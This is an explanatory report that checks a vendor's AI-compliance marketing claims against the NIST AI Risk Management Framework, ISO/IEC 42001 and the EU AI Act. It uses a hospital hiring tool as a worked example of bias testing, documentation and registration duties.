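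BigID's phrase could still be accurate in a narrower sense. A hospital might choose as one of its metrics the number of AI systems with unrestricted access to patient data, and BigID's software could probably count them. But NIST has not approved BigID's score, and a good score would not show that a company had followed the framework. A company that used only the score would also have to document everything the score doesn't measure.

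myctrl.tools' *Measure*, a copy of that part of the NIST framework, lists 22 items. Data scanning can help with the ones on privacy and security, but several others require testing the AI system itself.

Testing validity, for example, is a different task from searching for sensitive data. To check whether the hiring tool picks suitable people, the hospital could run it on past applications and compare its rankings with the judgement of experienced recruiters, or with how well the people who were hired later did their jobs. The second comparison would leave out rejected applicants, since nobody knows how they would have done.

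Bias also needs a test of the tool's output. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women with similar qualifications apply, and the tool shortlists 60 of the men and 30 of the women:

selection rate for men = 60 / 200 = 30%

selection rate for women = 30 / 200 = 15%

Women are half as likely as men to reach the shortlist. This could happen even if the tool never received the applicants' sex, because it could pick up related signals such as career breaks or membership of a women's sports club. A scanner would find no column for sex and might rate the data as fairly harmless. The hospital needs to know the applicants' sex to calculate the shortlisting rates for women and men, so a good bias test can require more sensitive data than the tool uses.

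BigID offers "bias detection" in its overview of the framework, but only "bias detection in data" in its longer guide. Checking the data is worthwhile because it could reveal, for example, that only a tenth of the past applications used for training came from women. But a model trained on balanced data can still produce biased results.

Some of the remaining work involves talking to people. EPIC, a US privacy group, interprets the Measure function to include feedback from stakeholders and the perspectives of affected communities. NIST also wants regular assessments to involve independent assessors or internal experts who did not help build the system. BigID's workflow could send these people a form and store their answers, but a company would have to find them and give them the time and authority to disagree.

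### Revisions to the framework and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST did not publish a new version of the framework in 2025 and is still revising version 1.0 in 2026. In its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. It is uncertain how much of the material on fairness and harmful bias will survive, so a company with assessment templates based on version 1.0 should expect to recheck them. NIST plans to update the playbook after the framework.

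The agency has continued to publish additions, including a profile for generative AI in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026. Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, reports that an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in documents other than statutes. NIST has accordingly renamed its general AI topic page *Super intelligence*, but the page still lists the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

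BigID also links its tools to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, including policies, responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audits and continual improvement. Unlike the NIST framework, the standard sets requirements against which an outside body can certify an organisation. In *AI TRiSM*, BigID offers visibility, reporting and evidence collection to support the standard, and an auditor might well accept an AI inventory or a record of completed assessments as evidence. BigID goes further in *Operationalize Trustworthy AI with the NIST AI RMF*, where it promises to monitor "compliance" with the NIST framework, ISO 42001 and the EU AI Act together. ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers an organisation's management system, so the hospital could be certified and still have a hiring tool that fails the Act's requirements.

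## How BigID's compliance claims compare with the Act

BigID's *EU AI Act Compliance*, a solution brief from 2025, has a six-row table that matches the company's features to requirements of the Act. Five rows correspond to duties in the Act, and the sixth corresponds to a principle of the GDPR. The table has no article numbers and does not distinguish providers from deployers. Most of the duties fall on providers of high-risk systems and start in December 2027 at the earliest.

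| Row in the brief | Nearest rule | What the features supply | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance and quality | Article 10 | Inventory, labels and origin of the data | Judge whether the data suits the system's purpose and the people affected |
| Risk management | Article 9 | Alerts about sensitive data, risk scores | Identify possible harms, test the system, reduce the risks |
| Transparency and documentation | Article 11, Annex IV | Data descriptions, usage logs, risk profiles | Explain the design and report test results |
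| Traceability and explainability | Articles 12 to 14 | Maps of data flows | Build event logs, make outputs understandable, let people override them |
| Purpose limitation and lawful processing | GDPR | Limits on who can use which data | Decide whether the use is lawful |
| Registration and monitoring | Articles 49 and 72 | RoPA, information about models | Register in the EU database, track how the system performs |

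### Data governance and sensitive data

In the first row, BigID promises to classify and inventory AI data "to ensure completeness, accuracy, and relevance". Article 10, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, ties similar requirements to a purpose. Training, validation and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors "in view of the intended purpose".

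Suppose the hospital group built its hiring tool, which makes it the provider, and trained the tool on ten years of applications from one city. BigID's software could label the personal data and show which database the applications came from, which would help because Article 10 also covers the data's origin and the original reason for collecting it. But if the group starts using the tool in a region where many applicants trained abroad, the data could be complete and accurate and still not represent them, and someone who knows those applicants has to notice the problem.

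BigID also offers to eliminate "risky or unauthorized training sets". Removing sensitive data is often sensible, but a company may need some of it to test for bias. Article 4a allows providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus moved this rule from Article 10. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the Omnibus also extended the rule beyond providers of high-risk systems. The rule already applies, so companies can test for bias before the high-risk duties begin. The hospital does not need Article 4a to compare shortlisting rates for men and women, because sex is not a special category under the GDPR, but it would need the article to compare rates by ethnicity.

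The permission comes with conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough for the test.
- The company protects the data with strong security, such as pseudonymisation, and limits its reuse.
- Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
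- The company's RoPA explains why the test needed this data.

BigID's software could help with several of these by restricting access, finding leftover copies and maintaining the RoPA. But a rule that automatically strips ethnicity from every AI dataset would make the test impossible. A customer would need an exception for approved bias tests, preferably with an end date.

### Risk management and documentation

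Article 9 requires a provider to manage risks throughout a system's life. The provider must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and evaluate them for both intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must take measures against these risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

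BigID offers to flag sensitive data and automate risk scoring. An alert about health details in job applications would identify a real privacy risk, but it would not show that recruiters have stopped reading the applications a hiring tool ranks low, a kind of misuse the tool's provider should foresee.

Article 9 also requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they set beforehand. The hospital might require the shortlisting rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men. The tool in the earlier bias example would fail, because it shortlisted women at half the rate of men.

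The Act does not prescribe the 80% figure, so the hospital would have to choose a threshold and be able to defend it. BigID's score has no obvious use in this calculation.

Documentation is a better match, but still a partial one. Annex IV lists what a provider's technical file must contain. BigID's lineage and classification records could fill in much of the part on training data, which covers where the data came from, its scope and its main characteristics. Its access records might help with the part on cybersecurity. But most of the file describes the AI system itself, including its general logic, what its designers chose to optimise and how accurate it is for particular groups of people. The file must also include test reports signed and dated by the responsible people.

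The provider must prepare the file before the system goes on the market and keep it for ten years. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission must create. The Omnibus extended this option to "small mid-cap" companies, which, according to Orrick, have fewer than 750 employees and stay within certain financial limits.

### Traceability, purpose and registration

A lineage map and an event log record different things. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically while they run, and providers and deployers must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. A log for the hiring tool might show when it ranked a group of applicants and whether a recruiter changed the order, while BigID's lineage map might show that the applications came from the HR database. Neither would explain why the tool ranked one applicant above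 another.

BigID says that mapping data flows will "support explainability and human oversight". It could help in a limited way, for example by letting an engineer trace a strange ranking to a faulty data source. But Article 13 requires systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output, and to come with instructions that describe their limits. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system, override its output and stop it. It also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Meeting these requirements depends mostly on interface design and staff training.

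The purpose limitation row is about the GDPR, which continues to apply alongside the AI Act. Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects personal data for one purpose cannot freely reuse it for an incompatible one. BigID's access controls can help enforce this limit. For example, they could stop a marketing model from reading data that the hospital collected for treatment, but someone must first decide that the model should not have access. The purpose of processing data is also different from an AI system's intended purpose, so a hiring tool could use every record lawfully under the GDPR and still fail the AI Act's requirements.

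In the registration row, BigID offers to maintain a RoPA (record of processing activities) and model metadata for "compliance reporting and system registration". A RoPA is an internal record that the organisation shows to the data protection authority on request, but Article 49 requires the provider of an Annex III system to register itself and the system in an EU database, with details such as the system's trade name, intended purpose and instructions for use. Critical infrastructure systems go in national registers instead. Public authorities that deploy Annex III systems must also register their use, while private deployers generally do not have to.

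Some information in a RoPA could help with the registration, but RoPA entries do not correspond one to one with AI systems. A hospital's RoPA might have a single entry for recruitment that covers three AI systems, or no entry for a system that processes no personal data.

The same row also mentions monitoring. BigID tracks access to data and changes to model information, while the Act's post-market monitoring covers how a system performs after release, so that the provider can correct problems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Omnibus, calls on the Commission to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

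### Duties that remain with the company

BigID's software can supply evidence for some of the Act's larger tasks, but it cannot carry them out:

- Accuracy and robustness (Article 15): the provider has to test how often the system is right and how it copes with errors and attacks, and state the accuracy levels in the instructions. Controls on who can alter training data would help against data poisoning, one of the attacks named in the Act.
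- Human oversight (Articles 14 and 26): the provider designs the means of oversight, and the deployer assigns people with the competence and authority to use them.
- Quality management (Article 17): the provider needs written policies and procedures in at least 13 areas, including design control, incident reporting and the responsibilities of managers. BigID's features relate most directly to two of them, data management and record-keeping.
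- Conformity assessment (Article 43): the provider has to complete the correct procedure before marketing the system or putting it into service, and repeat it after a substantial modification.
- Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27): certain deployers have to assess how their use of the system could affect people's rights.

The last duty applies to public bodies and private companies that provide public services, for most Annex III systems. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital would therefore need an assessment for a hiring tool that a furniture maker could use without one. The assessment describes how and how often the deployer will use the system, who is likely to be affected and what harm they might suffer. It also covers human oversight and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including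 how people can complain. The deployer then sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

BigID's privacy assessments have become more useful for this since July, because the Omnibus lets a deployer refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment or copy them into the new document. For instance, the hospital could reuse its description of the applicants' data, but would probably have to add a section on unfair rejection.

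### Standards and the presumption of conformity

Under Article 40, AI systems that conform to harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the Act, but only with the requirements those standards cover. No compliance tool gives a system this presumption. If the standards are late or inadequate, Article 41 allows the Commission to adopt common specifications as an alternative.

Article 42 adds some narrower presumptions. Under one, the law presumes that a system meets Article 10's rule on suitability for its intended setting if the provider trained and tested it on data reflecting that setting. BigID's lineage records might help a provider prove where its data came from, but the presumption would depend on whether the data reflected that setting.

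The only standard published by October 2026 covers quality management, which falls under Article 17. The presumption of conformity in Article 40 covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, so the standard would probably not give a provider that presumption on accuracy or human oversight, even once the Official Journal of the European Union lists it. Common specifications were also delayed as of July 2026, according to the recitals in the Official Journal.

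A provider can comply without a harmonised standard, but it has to describe its own solutions in detail in the technical file. BigID's reports could form part of that description. They would have the same legal status as any other evidence, and an authority could find them insufficient.

### Three marketing statements

On the download page for a white paper, BigID says that "Most enterprise AI systems fall into the high-risk category". It gives no source there, and the best-known estimates are lower. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the original proposal put the share of high-risk AI applications at 5% to 15%. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, classified 106 business AI systems. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% low-risk, and could not clearly classify the other 40%. If all the unclear systems were high-risk, the total would be:

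18% + 40% = 58%

Most of the systems would be high-risk only if more than 80% of the unclear ones were. Both estimates are older than the final Act, and neither is a count of the systems companies use today. Even so, they make it look unlikely that most systems are high-risk.

The second statement comes from BigID's blog post *The EU AI Act Is Here*, which lists fraud detection among high-risk uses and tells companies with such systems that they are "already on the hook". Point 5(b) of Annex III makes credit scoring high-risk but excludes AI systems that detect financial fraud. A bank's tool for spotting suspicious card payments is therefore normally not high-risk. This is true even if the tool profiles customers, because the profiling rule only affects systems already listed in Annex III.

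Some fraud tools could still be high-risk under other points. For example, point 5(a) could cover a public authority's use of AI to withdraw benefits from people it suspects of fraud. BigID's list is also too broad on insurance underwriting, since Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals only in life and health insurance.

BigID's *EU AI Act Enforcement 2026 Guide* opens its main text with the third statement, "Regulators now conduct conformity assessment reviews with real teeth." For most Annex III systems, including hiring tools, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, without an outside body, under a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, checks the technical file against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring match the file.

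Biometric systems can require an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a national authority. The provider can choose internal control only if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body. Orrick adds that the Omnibus makes the EU's AI Office responsible for assessing some systems it supervises. Regulators will therefore conduct some conformity assessments, but "now" is wrong because the requirements being assessed do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Even under the original timetable, they would not have applied until August 2026.

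BigID may have meant that regulators can ask to see a provider's evidence. Regulators will have that power over high-risk systems, and much of the guide's practical advice is sound preparation for it, such as keeping version histories of training data and documenting bias tests and any fixes.

### BigID's own qualifications

BigID is more careful on its current compliance page, *Govern AI Risk. Prepare for the EU AI Act*. It mostly offers help with "readiness" there, and it notes that providers and deployers of high-risk systems have different responsibilities. When answering whether its software can identify high-risk systems, BigID says the software provides context for the customer's governance team. The customer's own compliance and risk review should determine the final legal classification.

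The page also gives a system's purpose a larger role than the 2025 table does. BigID lists the purpose, the impact of the system's decisions and the people affected as information that supports a risk review. The customer's staff would probably have to supply this information, as with BigID's other assessments.

BigID's *The EU AI Act Explained* advises organisations to begin by documenting their AI systems, the data those systems process, and the purposes and business processes involved. The Act does not require every company to keep a general list of its AI systems, but starting with one is practical because a company cannot classify a system it does not know it has. The same post also says, wrongly, that the type of data determines the level of risk.
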